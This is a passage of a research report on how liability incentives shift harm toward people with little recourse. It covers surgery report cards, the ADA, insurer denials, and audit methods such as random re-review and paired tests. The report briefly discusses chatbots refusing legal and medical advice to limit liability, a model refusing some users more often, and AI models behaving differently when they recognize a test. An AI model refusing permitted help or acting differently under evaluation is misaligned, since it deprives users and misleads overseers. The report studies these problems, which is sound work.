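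In *Racial profiling*, Werner, Asch and Polsky (2005) tested whether New York's report card on bypass surgery had affected Black and Hispanic patients, whom surgeons might assume to be at higher risk. They compared bypass surgery rates for white, Black and Hispanic patients before and after the report card's release, adjusting for changes in comparison states. The gap between white patients and the other two groups widened in New York after the release, but not in the comparison states. It did not widen for angioplasty or cardiac catheterization, two heart procedures that the report card did not cover, so a general change in cardiac care is an unlikely explanation. The gap in bypass surgery later shrank to about its earlier size.

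Other research suggests that surgeons were avoiding risk more broadly. NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* (2002) summarizes a study in which doctors and hospitals avoided all types of heart surgery for sicker patients after states introduced report cards. Those patients then had more heart failure and repeat heart attacks. The blog Healthcare Economist quotes a survey in which 67% of New York's cardiac surgeons had refused at least one patient they perceived as high risk in the previous year. Some of those refusals may have been sound medical judgment, but the worse outcomes among sicker patients suggest that not all were.

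Report cards may have helped minority patients who did get surgery. Commonwealth Fund's *Quality Report Cards, Selection of Cardiac Surgeons, and Racial Disparities* describes research by Mukamel and colleagues, who found that publishing the rates could improve minority patients' access to the best surgeons. This is compatible with the wider gap that Werner and colleagues found, because they studied who receives an operation, while Mukamel and colleagues studied who performs it.

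The report cards count every death, whether or not the family complains, so they give surgeons no reason to be less careful with patients who rarely sue. But they leave out patients whom surgeons turn away. Any measure that counts all the harm among people a provider accepts, and none among those it refuses, removes the incentive to take less care with some people but not the incentive to shift harm by refusing them service.

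### Jobs after the Americans with Disabilities Act

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) took effect for private employers in July 1992. It bans discrimination against disabled people in hiring, pay and dismissal, and requires employers to make reasonable accommodations, such as buying special equipment or changing someone's hours. Its effect on employment is evidence on withdrawal because employers faced legal liability, but the evidence is indirect because they used no AI.

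*Consequences of Employment Protection* (Acemoglu and Angrist, 2001) concluded that the Americans with Disabilities Act was a likely cause of a 10–15% overall decline in weeks worked by disabled people relative to people without disabilities. The paper used national survey data from 1987 to 1996. Among men aged 21 to 39, disabled people's relative work fell by 1.4 weeks a year in 1993 and by 2.9 weeks in 1995. Among women of the same age, it fell by 2.8 weeks in 1992 and by 5 weeks in 1994. Older disabled men also worked less for a time, but there was no clear effect on older women. The decline appeared larger in states with more discrimination complaints and in medium-sized firms, which the law covered but which were perhaps too small to absorb the costs easily.

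Complaints filed under a law against discrimination help explain how it could discourage hiring. Of those that disabled people filed with the federal agency enforcing the law, 62.9% concerned losing a job and only 9.4% concerned being refused one. Dismissed workers know who made the decision and what they lost, while rejected applicants may never learn why another candidate was chosen. Employers therefore took on more legal risk by hiring a disabled person than by rejecting one.

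But lawsuits probably weren't the main cost. Acemoglu and Angrist roughly estimate that they added between $1.50 and $12 a week to the cost of employing a disabled person, while accommodations added about $23. *Disaggregating Employment Protection* (Jolls and Prescott, 2004) separated the two more carefully by comparing states whose laws differed before the ADA. Some states already banned discrimination and required accommodation, some only banned discrimination, and three did neither. Soon after the ADA, employment of disabled people fell by about 10% in states where the duty to accommodate was new, relative to states that already had one. A new ban on discrimination had little or no effect.

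This weakens the idea that fear of lawsuits caused the withdrawal, because employers seem to have responded more to the cost of complying with the law than to the cost of being sued. Jolls and Prescott also found that employment in later years was no lower in states where the ADA changed the law than in states where it didn't, so something else probably explains the longer decline.

Some researchers doubt that the ADA caused even the early decline. Houtenville and Burkhauser (2004), in *Did the Employment of People with Disabilities Decline in the 1990s*, reproduced Acemoglu and Angrist's results and then counted only people who reported a disability in two consecutive years. Employment in this group began falling in the mid-1980s, soon after the government made disability benefits easier to get, and rose in 1992. Hotchkiss (2004), in *A Closer Look at the Employment Impact*, argues that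 a growing number of people who were already out of work were classified as disabled, which would lower the group's employment rate even if no employer changed its behavior. Acemoglu and Angrist had checked for this by following people whose disability status stayed the same. They found similar results for older men and younger women but mixed results for younger men.

The effect may also have differed among disabled people. Lise, Pastorino and Pistaferri (2023) used a survey with more detailed health questions in *Revisiting the Employment Effects of the Americans with Disabilities Act*. After the ADA, employment fell among people whose disability limited their work, but rose by about 12 percentage points among people with other disabilities. They suggest that the second group was cheaper to accommodate. But the survey's questions changed in 1990, and the trend in this group's employment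 before the law is hard to interpret, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Later evidence from employers gives less support to withdrawal. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur and colleagues sent applications to 6,016 accounting jobs and mentioned a disability in two thirds of them. The applications that mentioned a disability received 26% fewer expressions of interest, even though the disabilities were unlikely to affect the work. The gap was concentrated among private firms with fewer than 15 employees, which the ADA exempts. If fear of the ADA were the cause, the gap should have been largest among employers that the law covers.

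*Estimating the Effects of the ADA Amendments Act* (Button, Armour and Hollands, 2023) studied a later law that widened the definition of disability. The law either increased hiring or left it unchanged. The increase was clearest among people with physical conditions that employers wouldn't notice when hiring. This fits the theory, because employers have to identify members of a group to avoid hiring them. It also suggests that tools that predict health conditions from an application could make withdrawal easier.

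The ADA may have reduced employment for a few years among people employers expected to be expensive to accommodate. The evidence does not show that stronger rights generally reduce disabled people's access to work.

### Chatbots that decline to advise

A chatbot developer has a reason to withdraw from legal, medical and financial questions because the law rarely punishes a failure to help. In American and English law, people generally have no duty to assist a stranger. Exceptions such as a doctor's duty to existing patients are unlikely to cover someone asking a chatbot about a rash or an eviction notice. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, the conversation is evidence of what went wrong, but if it refuses to answer, the user would have to prove that the company owed them an answer and that a good one would have prevented the harm.

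The margin on a single answer is also tiny. If a company earns one cent from an answer that carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $100,000 judgment, its expected liability is ten cents, ten times what it earns, so refusing looks like the better financial choice. The company still has a reason to answer, because users will leave if the chatbot refuses too often, but that reason applies less to people who were never going to pay.

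Developers' published rules acknowledge this pressure. Anthropic's constitution, the January 2026 document that describes how its Claude models should behave, treats unhelpful answers as having real downsides and asks for frank advice based on care for the user rather than defensive caution. But it also tells Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harm its behavior could cause Anthropic. It says Claude should tell users when it can't help, which at least lets them look elsewhere.

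In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI listed protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as one of the document's goals. It told models to give people useful information on legal, medical and financial matters without giving advice that could require a professional license, and to keep disclaimers short. Its October 2025 usage policies also barred customers from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without involving a licensed professional. News reports described this as a ban on ChatGPT answering health questions, but OpenAI said the model's behavior had not changed.

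These rules are direct evidence that both companies consider liability when deciding how their models should answer. They don't show how often concern about liability leads to a refusal, and at least one measure of caution has fallen. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) found that the share of language models' answers to medical questions with a disclaimer fell from about 26% in 2022 to about 1% in 2025. Competition for users may have outweighed fear of lawsuits, although an answer without a disclaimer can still be too vague to use.

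There is little research on who loses when chatbots withhold help. The closest result is from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that one older model refused less educated, non-native English speakers more often, but nothing links this to liability. Even a uniform policy could affect people unequally. Advice to consult a lawyer is more useful to higher-income Americans, who are more often confident that they can find one they can afford. But people who can't pay for a second opinion are also the most exposed to a confident wrong answer, so a refusal sometimes protects them.

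### When to expect drift, withdrawal or both

Withdrawal is more likely when an organization can refuse people, the risk of injury is high, and the work earns little. Drift is more likely when the organization has to deal with them. A benefits agency must decide every application, and an insurer must process claims from customers it has already accepted, so they can reduce liability only by changing how carefully they handle each case. This puts people who seldom contest decisions at risk. An insurer could do both, by avoiding expensive customers when it sells policies and underpaying claims from customers who are unlikely to object.

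Both can also harm the same person, because expected liability depends on the risk of injury as well as on recourse. A frail patient who claims half as often as others adds $200 of expected liability at the clinic described earlier. The clinic accepts that patient if private insurance leaves it a margin of $300, but not if Medicaid leaves it $80. A patient it refuses may go to a clinic that takes everyone, where managers have little financial reason to spend more on the safety of people who rarely sue. An injury from treatment there would not appear in the first clinic's records and would probably not lead to a complaint against the second.

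## How can the drift be detected when the people harmed do not complain?

Drift moves harm toward people who rarely complain, so complaint records are a poor place to look for it. Investigators need a way to count unreported harm. Researchers have developed several methods, mostly while studying other problems such as wrongful insurance denials, tax audits and damaged street trees. No published study appears to have used these methods to test for drift. The studies below are therefore good evidence of what each method can measure, but only indirect evidence that it would expose a liability-minimizing system.

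### A group that looks better off because it complains less

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims from each of two groups of patients, and 200 of the denials in group A and 400 in group B are wrongful. Patients contest 40% of the wrongful denials in group A and 5% in group B. Suppose also, for simplicity, that nobody contests a correct denial and that the insurer reverses every contested denial.

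| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrongful denials | 200 | 400 |
| Contested and reversed | 80 | 20 |
| Wrongful and uncontested | 120 | 380 |
| Errors expected in 200 uncontested denials | about 26 | about 78 |

A manager who counts complaints will see 80 from group A and 20 from group B, and may conclude that the insurer treats group B better. The overturn rate doesn't help, because it is 100% in both groups.

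Random re-review gives the right answer. Of group A's 920 uncontested denials, 120 are wrong, or 13%, so experts who check a random 200 should find about 26 errors. Of group B's 980, 380 are wrong, or 39%, so they should find about 78. The gap is 26 percentage points, and its 95% interval is

0.26 ± 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/200 + 0.39 × 0.61/200) = 0.26 ± 0.08

or roughly 18 to 34 points. Checking 400 files is enough to rule out chance as the explanation.

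The same files also show how much recourse each group has. The sample implies about 120 uncontested errors in group A, and the insurer has 80 contested ones on record, so the contest rate is 80 out of 200, or 40%. The same calculation for group B gives about 5%. Appeal records alone could not provide these rates because they don't show how many people had an error to contest.

### An overturn rate is not an error rate

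The overturn rate covers only the denials that people appealed, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to help. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that patients and providers appealed between 2014 and 2016, according to *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), a report from the US health department's Office of Inspector General. But when reviewers checked a random sample of prior authorization denials from 2019, they found that 13% were wrong. The years and the mix of denials differ, but much of the gap probably reflects which denials people chose to appeal.

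A reversal also doesn't prove that the original decision was a mistake. The doctor may have left out a document and supplied it on appeal, as KFF points out. In June 2024, insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The inspector general takes this as a sign that insurers had wrongly denied some patients necessary care. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another explanation. A plan's public star rating suffers if the insurer upholds a denial and then loses at the automatic outside review, so an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to concede them.

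Patients and providers appealed only 18% of those nursing facility denials. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial that survived an appeal was right, at least 17% of all the denials were wrong. The figure could be as high as 99% if every denial that nobody appealed was also wrong. Further analysis of the appeals cannot narrow that range.

### Random re-review

For its 2022 study, the HHS Office of Inspector General obtained a list of every denial that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It drew a random sample that included 247 eligible prior authorization denials. Billing experts checked them against Medicare's coverage rules, and physicians read the records when a case raised a medical question. One physician could confirm a denial, but only a panel of three could conclude that the patient needed the care, which favored the insurers.

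The reviewers estimated that 13.3% of the denials were wrong, with a 95% interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. Only 2.8% of all denials were both wrong and reversed within three months, so roughly four in five wrongful denials remained in place. One insurer refused a 91-year-old with worsening back pain a $297 scan because the patient had not first completed six weeks of treatment, which Medicare's rules do not require. It had not reversed the denial when the inspector general asked for the file. Insurers reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed, so the main obstacle for these patients seems to have been starting an appeal.

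Checking a random file can also expose errors in many others. While preparing one file, an insurer found a programming error that it said might have affected 163 other payment requests.

The study can't show whether wrongful denials fell more heavily on people with less recourse, because the inspector general designed the sample to represent types of denial and sizes of insurer, not groups of patients. The sample was also too small for most such comparisons. If the true error rates were 10% for one group and 16% for another, splitting the 247 cases evenly would give a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than the 6-point gap. Cutting the margin to 3 points would take about 960 cases from each group.

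Re-review depends on what is in the file. The inspector general could not verify that insurers had handed over everything, and reviewers can't approve care that the notes don't support. If clinics serving poorer patients keep less detailed records, reviewers will uphold some medically wrong denials and undercount errors among people with little recourse. Reviewers also need a clear standard, and in some of the 2019 cases Medicare's guidance was too vague to determine whether insurers could add their own conditions.

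An auditor should also choose the files after the decisions are final, because staff who know which cases an auditor will check can take more care with those. Some American cities similarly had cleaner air on days when monitors were running.

### Random audits of people the system did not select

Re-review works when an organization has already examined everyone's case. But a tax agency learns whether a return was wrong only if it audits that return, and a fraud investigator learns nothing about claims the software never flagged. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. If an agency audits one neighbourhood heavily, it will find more errors there, even if people elsewhere make just as many.

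Auditing some people at random detects the drift without relying on complaints. The IRS does this with its research audits, which examine a return almost line by line and made up about 2% of the audits of 2014 returns. Elzayn and colleagues combined them with ordinary audits to calculate how likely people with similar errors were to be audited. Suppose random audits imply that 1,000 people in each of two groups underreported their taxes by more than $5,000, and ordinary audits caught 30 of them in the first group and 10 in the second. People who underreported by that much then had a 3% chance of an audit in the first group and a 1% chance in the second.

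Random audits are expensive and burden people nobody suspected. Even intensive audits can miss hidden income. If the agency treats an unanswered letter as proof of an error, as the IRS does in its mail audits, an auditor would have to follow up on those cases by phone or in person.

### Repeated reports of the same problem

When nobody can check a random sample, researchers can sometimes use the reports themselves to estimate how readily people report a problem. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) gives a method for city services, where several residents may report the same fallen tree. A neighbourhood with few reports might have few fallen trees or residents who seldom report them. The first report of a tree establishes that it has fallen, and the number of later reports shows how quickly people there tend to report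 a problem they can all see.

The method assumes that people report a problem independently and at a steady average rate. It estimates that rate by dividing the number of repeat reports by the time during which the city could have received them. If two neighbourhoods each have 50 fallen trees, all left in place for 10 days after the first report, each neighbourhood has 500 tree-days. If one sends 100 repeat reports, its rate is 0.2 per tree per day, and a newly fallen tree waits an average of 5 days for its first report. If the other sends 25, its rate is 0.05 and the average wait is 20 days. The rate also gives the share of problems that nobody reports. If a community group clears every tree after 30 days, the city will never hear about 22% of the trees in the slower neighbourhood, compared with 0.2% in the other.

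Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York City. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition waited an average of 2.2 days for a first report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Reporting was faster in places with higher incomes, more college graduates, more white residents and higher voter turnout. The turnout result gives some support to Hamilton's use of turnout as a proxy for a community's ability to resist a waste facility. Areas that reported quickly had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, so simple counts would have misrepresented who reports. The overall pattern was similar in Chicago, though some demographic factors were related to reporting differently.

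Slow reporting was only part of the delay. Bronx residents reported dangerous trees quickly, but the city took a long time to deal with them.

Passers-by cannot see and report a wrongful insurance denial. Liu and colleagues caution that their method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in an apartment, where the people who might report are likely to talk to each other. The method could still work for a software fault that affects many customers separately, like the insurer's programming error. An investigator would need to recognize that their complaints concern the same fault, which is hard when each customer sees only a denial letter.

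### Paired tests

A paired test gives an organization two cases that differ in only one detail. Ameri and colleagues used a similar approach when they sent employers job applications that did or did not mention a disability, and Jiang and colleagues used it with chatbot customers who did or did not say they were short of money. To test whether an organization responds to signs of legal recourse, one customer might mention a sister who is a lawyer, while the other mentions a sister who is a dentist. Both messages mention a sister so that any difference in treatment isn't a reaction to a longer or more personal message.

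Suppose a tester sends 500 such pairs of refund requests to a chatbot. It pays both customers in 300 pairs and neither in 120. In 60 pairs it pays only the customer with the lawyer, and in 20 it pays only the other one. The refund rate is therefore 8 percentage points higher for the customers with a lawyer. If the lawyer made no difference, the 80 pairs in which only one customer was paid should divide about evenly, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests.

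This method suits chatbots because thousands of conversations cost little and the tester decides what the right answer is. Insurance claims are harder to imitate. An outsider can't legally file a claim for an invented injury, and can't fake a hospital's record of contesting denials, which may be the insurer's most useful clue to whether a denial will be contested. The insurer could run the test itself by taking old claims, changing only the provider's appeal history, and rerunning them through its software.

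A paired test detects only responses to the signals that the tester thinks to vary. The model in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to target users who liked red, and a test that varied only mentions of lawyers would have missed this. An auditor with access to past cases could first train a model to find which details predict complaints, then vary those. Some AI models also recognize tests and behave differently in them, so good results are less reliable when the test customers are obviously artificial.

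Even a clear result measures how the system responds to a signal, not how many people it harms. If hardly any real customers mention a lawyer, how the chatbot responds to those who do will have little effect on who bears the harm.

### Before and after a change in recourse

If a system treats people worse because they seldom contest its decisions, it should treat them better once contesting becomes easier. Changes in the law that make contesting easier can therefore provide a test. Saha and Mohai's comparison of waste sites before and after opposition became common was a rough version of this test. A more convincing study would also follow a similar group whose recourse stayed the same.

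Suppose one state starts automatically sending every denial to an outside reviewer, and a neighbouring state does not. Before the change, random re-review shows that insurers in both states wrongly deny 16% of claims from low-recourse patients and 10% from others, a gap of 6 points. A year later, the gap is still 6 points in the neighbouring state but has fallen to 2 in the state with automatic review. The reform appears to have reduced the gap by about 4 points, provided nothing else affected it in only one of the states.

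The study would have to measure errors by re-reviewing decisions in both years, because a reform that makes appeals easier will raise the number of appeals even if decisions improve. It would also need to last long enough for insurers to retrain their systems, since a model trained on old appeals will still predict that the same people won't appeal. And it should count the people insurers stop serving, because otherwise an insurer's withdrawal could look like an improvement.

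### Rerunning the selection under another objective

An investigator who has the cases and their true outcomes can check whom a system would have selected with a different goal. The best example is Elzayn and colleagues' simulation of tax audits, in which the racial gap reversed when the goal changed.

The researchers also used the simulations to infer the real system's objective. The IRS shared information about its selection process with members of the team but restricted what they could publish, so the researchers compared actual audits with their own models' predictions. Among people claiming the EITC, audits correlated closely with predicted overclaims of credits and much less closely with predicted total underreporting. From this and government documents describing the program's aim, they concluded that the choice of objective contributed to the gap.

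An auditor could use the same approach to test an insurer for liability minimization. One model would predict which denials are wrong, using random re-review, and another would predict which denials patients will contest. The auditor would then check which model's predictions better match the files the insurer sends to its human reviewers. If the insurer sent them the denials patients were likely to appeal but left others unchecked that were just as likely to be wrong, it would be acting as though it were minimizing liability, even if its documents said otherwise.

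This comparison can fail when the two predictions are nearly the same, which will happen if most people contest decisions that wrong them. The informative cases are denials that are probably wrong but unlikely to be appealed. A simulation also can't show how people would respond to the new objective. For example, taxpayers might report business income differently if they learned that the IRS was checking it more often.

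### Working without data on race or income

Many organizations do not record their customers' race, and American lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages. Researchers therefore often estimate it from names and addresses. The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census figures on surnames with figures on where people live. For a person with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to racial group r is

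P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) · P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | s) · P(g | r′)

where the sum covers every group r′. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black, and the person's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents but only 1 in 50,000 of everyone else. The formula multiplies 0.3 by 1/10,000 and 0.7 by 1/50,000, and the result is a 68% probability that the person is Black. It assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race, which is often untrue because relatives live near each other.

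Treating these guesses as facts distorts the measured gap between groups. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that each labelled group mixes people from several real ones. Suppose an insurer denies 20% of Black customers' claims and 10% of white customers', a true gap of 10 points. If one in five customers labelled Black is really white, and one in 20 labelled white is really Black, the measured rates will be 18% and 10.5%, a gap of 7.5 points.

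Errors in estimated race can also make a racial gap look larger than it is. *STRATA* (2025), a paper on a newer method of estimating race, cites research that found the older method often labels minority residents of affluent areas as white. The people it still labels as minority are then poorer on average, so a gap caused partly by poverty can look like a larger racial gap. According to the same paper, errors in estimated race distorted the measured gap in small-business loan approvals by up to 43%. Xin and colleagues compared estimated race with the race that North Carolina voters reported, and found that the errors could make differences in car insurance premiums look smaller or larger than they were. This matters because Colorado's draft testing rules for insurers and New York's guidance both contemplate using estimated race.

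*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) proves that names and addresses usually can't determine the true gap. An insurer might deny 20 claims, one per customer, in an area with 50 Black and 50 white customers. All 20 could belong to Black customers, a denial rate of 40% against zero for white customers, or all 20 could belong to white customers. The totals are the same either way. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the full range of gaps that fit the data, which narrows when names and addresses predict race well.

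For tax audits, that range was too wide to show even which group the IRS audited more. Elzayn and colleagues narrowed it with two estimates that err in opposite directions. One weights each taxpayer by the probability b of being Black. The other fits a straight line relating b to the chance of an audit. If Y records whether the IRS audited someone and B whether the person is Black, then in a large sample

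weighted estimate = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

line estimate = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The weighted estimate is too low if, among people with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others. The line estimate is too high if, among people of the same race, audits become more common as that probability rises. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the researchers matched to North Carolina voter records, so the true gap in 2014 was probably between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. The researchers could not confirm the second condition for taxpayers who did not claim the EITC, so the upper limit for that group is less secure.

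A study of drift may not need data on race, because its central variable is recourse, and an organization's appeal records are better evidence of recourse than a surname is. An auditor could use those records to predict how likely each person was to contest a denial, sort the denials into bands by that likelihood, and re-review a random sample from each band. Re-review would also correct the prediction's main weakness, which is that some groups appeal rarely because the insurer rarely wrongs them. Estimates of race and income would still help show who is in the low-recourse bands.

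### Telling drift from ordinary bias

A group with little recourse may suffer more errors for unrelated reasons, such as incomplete records, more complicated cases, or prejudice among the system's designers. To attribute the difference to drift, an investigator needs to show that people with less recourse suffer more harm in otherwise similar cases, and that the harm changes when the system's objective or people's recourse changes.

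Any comparison between groups has to account for differences in need and risk. In June 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers and their contractors denied 40% of requests for skilled nursing care from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11% of other requests. Nursing home residents may be less able to appeal, but they may also be less likely to qualify for short-term skilled care. The HHS Office of Inspector General asked the agency that runs Medicare to find out why the rates differ. Reviewing the files would show how many denials were wrong in each group, and comparing patients with similar conditions would show whether medical need explained the rest of the gap.

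Recourse should also matter within a racial or income group. If low-income patients at a hospital with a large billing department suffer fewer wrongful denials than equally sick, equally poor patients at a small clinic, income can't explain the difference. But an investigator who controls for which provider submitted the claim would remove the difference that the insurer might be using. The investigator should adjust for factors that affect whether a claim is valid, but not for those that affect whether someone is likely to contest a denial.

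To find out whether the system itself directs errors toward people with less recourse, an investigator must count the errors in the original decisions, before any appeals. In the example of 2,000 denials, group B has 67% of the wrongful denials before appeals and 76% of those that remain afterward, because group A gets more of its denials reversed. That increase would occur even if the insurer had never considered who appeals.

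None of these comparisons proves that the objective is responsible. To test that, an auditor could train two versions of the system, one that counts every error the experts found and one that counts only contested errors. Both versions should learn from the same re-reviewed cases, so that a difference between them can't come from one having seen more examples. If the version trained on contested errors makes a larger share of its mistakes with low-recourse patients than the other version does, the objective is shifting harm toward them. If both versions show the same gap, the cause is probably something else, such as missing records.

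As a second check, an auditor could retrain the system on simulated records in which the low-recourse group contests decisions as often as everyone else. The gap should shrink if unequal recourse caused it. An actual reform of recourse would provide stronger evidence because it would also show how managers and staff respond.

### What an outside auditor needs

Most of this work is impossible with the figures companies publish. American insurers must now report some results of prior authorization, but only as percentages. KFF notes that an insurer reporting that it approved 0% of appeals does not have to say whether it received any. Insurers also do not have to give reasons or break the results down by type of service. Medicare's administrators expect to require more detail by type of service from 2027, but KFF expects the data to take several years to become available.

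An audit of written policies can't replace access to cases either. In November 2026, UnitedHealth released an audit that found minor problems with how it develops its medical policies. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reported in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* that the audit did not evaluate how the company applies those policies, so it could not detect wrongful denials in any group of patients.

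| What the auditor needs | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| A list of every decision, with the right to choose the sample | Random re-review that the organization can't steer |
| The file as it stood on the day of the decision, with the reason given | Separating a mistake from a document that arrived later |
| All appeals and complaints, including who started them and why any reversal occurred | Contest rates, and a check on whether reversals corrected errors |
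| The system's scores, inputs, training labels and objective, with the date of each version | Finding signals of recourse, and comparing results before and after an update |
| A working copy of the system | Paired tests and reruns under another objective |
| Names and addresses, or a trusted party who can match them to other records | Estimates of race and income, with bounds |
| Records of people the organization turned away | Detecting withdrawal |

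Names and medical files are sensitive, but the auditor does not have to see all of them. In the tax study, Treasury staff matched names to voter records in a separate, secured system and gave the other researchers anonymized results. A working copy of the system being audited is probably harder to get, since even the court in the UnitedHealth case did not make the company hand over its program's source code.

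## What can designers and operators change in the system?

An organization that finds harm shifting toward people with little recourse can change the system's objective, or keep the objective and add limits and checks. The evidence on these remedies comes mainly from a health-care algorithm, a lender and a group of hospitals. None of these cases involved an attempt to correct a liability-minimizing system, so the evidence from the algorithm and the lender is indirect, and the hospitals provide only an analogy.

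### Counting harm instead of complaints

In the earlier example of two groups with 1,000 files each, an insurer paying $50 a review checked only group A's files, because group B contests only 5% of wrongful denials. Suppose a wrongful denial costs any patient $5,000, and the insurer counts this loss instead of its own liability. A review lowers the chance of a wrongful denial by 8 percentage points, so it prevents an average of 0.08 × $5,000 = $400 of harm in either group. This exceeds the $50 cost, so every file is worth reviewing.

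Reviewing group B's 1,000 files as well costs $50,000. Wrongful denials fall from 120 to 40, which saves patients $400,000. But patients would have contested only 4 of the 80 prevented denials, so the insurer saves $32,000 in liability and ends up $18,000 worse off. A manager who minimizes the insurer's costs will decline the extra reviews, even though patients would gain more than twenty times what the insurer would lose.

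The insurer's decision would change if its objective added more than $225 for each wrongful denial. That threshold is less than a twentieth of the patient's loss, so a rough estimate of harm would be good enough here.

To train a system this way, a developer would have to pay for random re-review. The organization could still game the objective by defining "wrongful" narrowly or placing a very low value on harms it rarely has to pay for.

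### A health algorithm trained on the wrong label

American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race. It was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the manufacturer had trained it to predict health spending.

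At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. This gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Closing the gap in a simulation raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Spending understates illness in people who get less care, much as appeals undercount errors against people who don't appeal.

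The software predicted spending about equally well for both races, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found almost nothing wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* similarly argues that cost would have passed conventional validity tests as a measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models on the same data with different labels. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

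| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Spending on emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, just as changing the target reversed the racial gap in the simulated tax audits. But the selected patients accounted for less of the spending, which is a drawback for an organization that runs the programme to save money.

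The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that a bad label can cause a disparity and that a better one can remove most of it. But the manufacturer tested the new label on existing records, so the result does not show how it would affect patients' care.

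Later research is more cautious about replacement labels. People who struggle to get care may have illnesses that no doctor has recorded, a problem that *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes in medical data generally. In a diabetes example from *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), a model trained on doctors' diagnoses underestimated risk for every group once blood tests were taken into account. The error was worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though the model had data on race.

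A developer who can't replace a label may be able to correct it. If the developer assumes that group B contests 5% of wrongful denials, 5 contested denials imply 100 wrongful ones. But if the true contest rate is 10%, there were only 50. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) proposes a more sophisticated correction that also depends on what developers know. It improves accuracy when they know a lot about how the label differs from the truth. When they don't, it can at least show how much the predictions depend on their assumptions.

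### Removing clues about who will complain

An operator can also remove inputs that predict whether someone will contest a decision, such as whether they have a lawyer, their past complaints or their neighbourhood. Without any such inputs, the insurer in the earlier example would review every file at $50 each.

Removing only some of the inputs might be enough. Suppose the remaining inputs only let the insurer split its patients into two halves, one that contests 30% of wrongful denials and one that contests 15%. Each review would then save the insurer $192 in the first half and $96 in the second, so it would still review everyone. But if its staff had time for only 1,000 reviews, it would give them all to the first half.

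Removing an input can also make a model more accurate when the model is trained on a proxy for the true outcome. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove that a developer should drop a variable if, once the other inputs are taken into account, it is related to the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. The proof assumes the variable has a linear effect on the prediction.

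Their main example is a model that uses arrests as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, but the police are more likely to arrest that person again. A hospital's appeal history could mislead an insurer's model in the same way. If hospitals with large billing departments submit better-documented claims, their patients may suffer fewer wrongful denials but contest more of them. A model trained on contested denials would then direct reviewers to the hospitals that need them least.

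Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on synthetic patient data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. They trained one model to predict spending from 150 variables and another from only the 128 that described current health, leaving out demographics and past spending. The second model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients at every programme size.

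Removing a variable can backfire, though. If insurers wrongly deny more claims from small clinics, a model without data on which clinic sent a claim will be worse at detecting those errors. A developer needs the true outcome for at least a sample of cases to know whether removing a variable helps.

Other variables can also supply the information that was removed. The health software produced a racial gap without using race, and an insurer that deletes past complaints still has the patient's address, language and hospital. Relman Colfax, a law firm, spent three years as independent monitor of Upstart, an AI lending platform. Its *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) found no single input that seemed to act as a close proxy for race, but warned that inputs can combine inside a machine-learning model to form a proxy that the firm's tests could not detect.

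To check for a remaining signal, an operator could train a second model to predict appeals from the inputs that are left. The check would miss an operator who games the rule simply by hiding the lawyer's letter from the software but showing it to the adjuster who decides the claim.

### A limit on errors in the worst-served group

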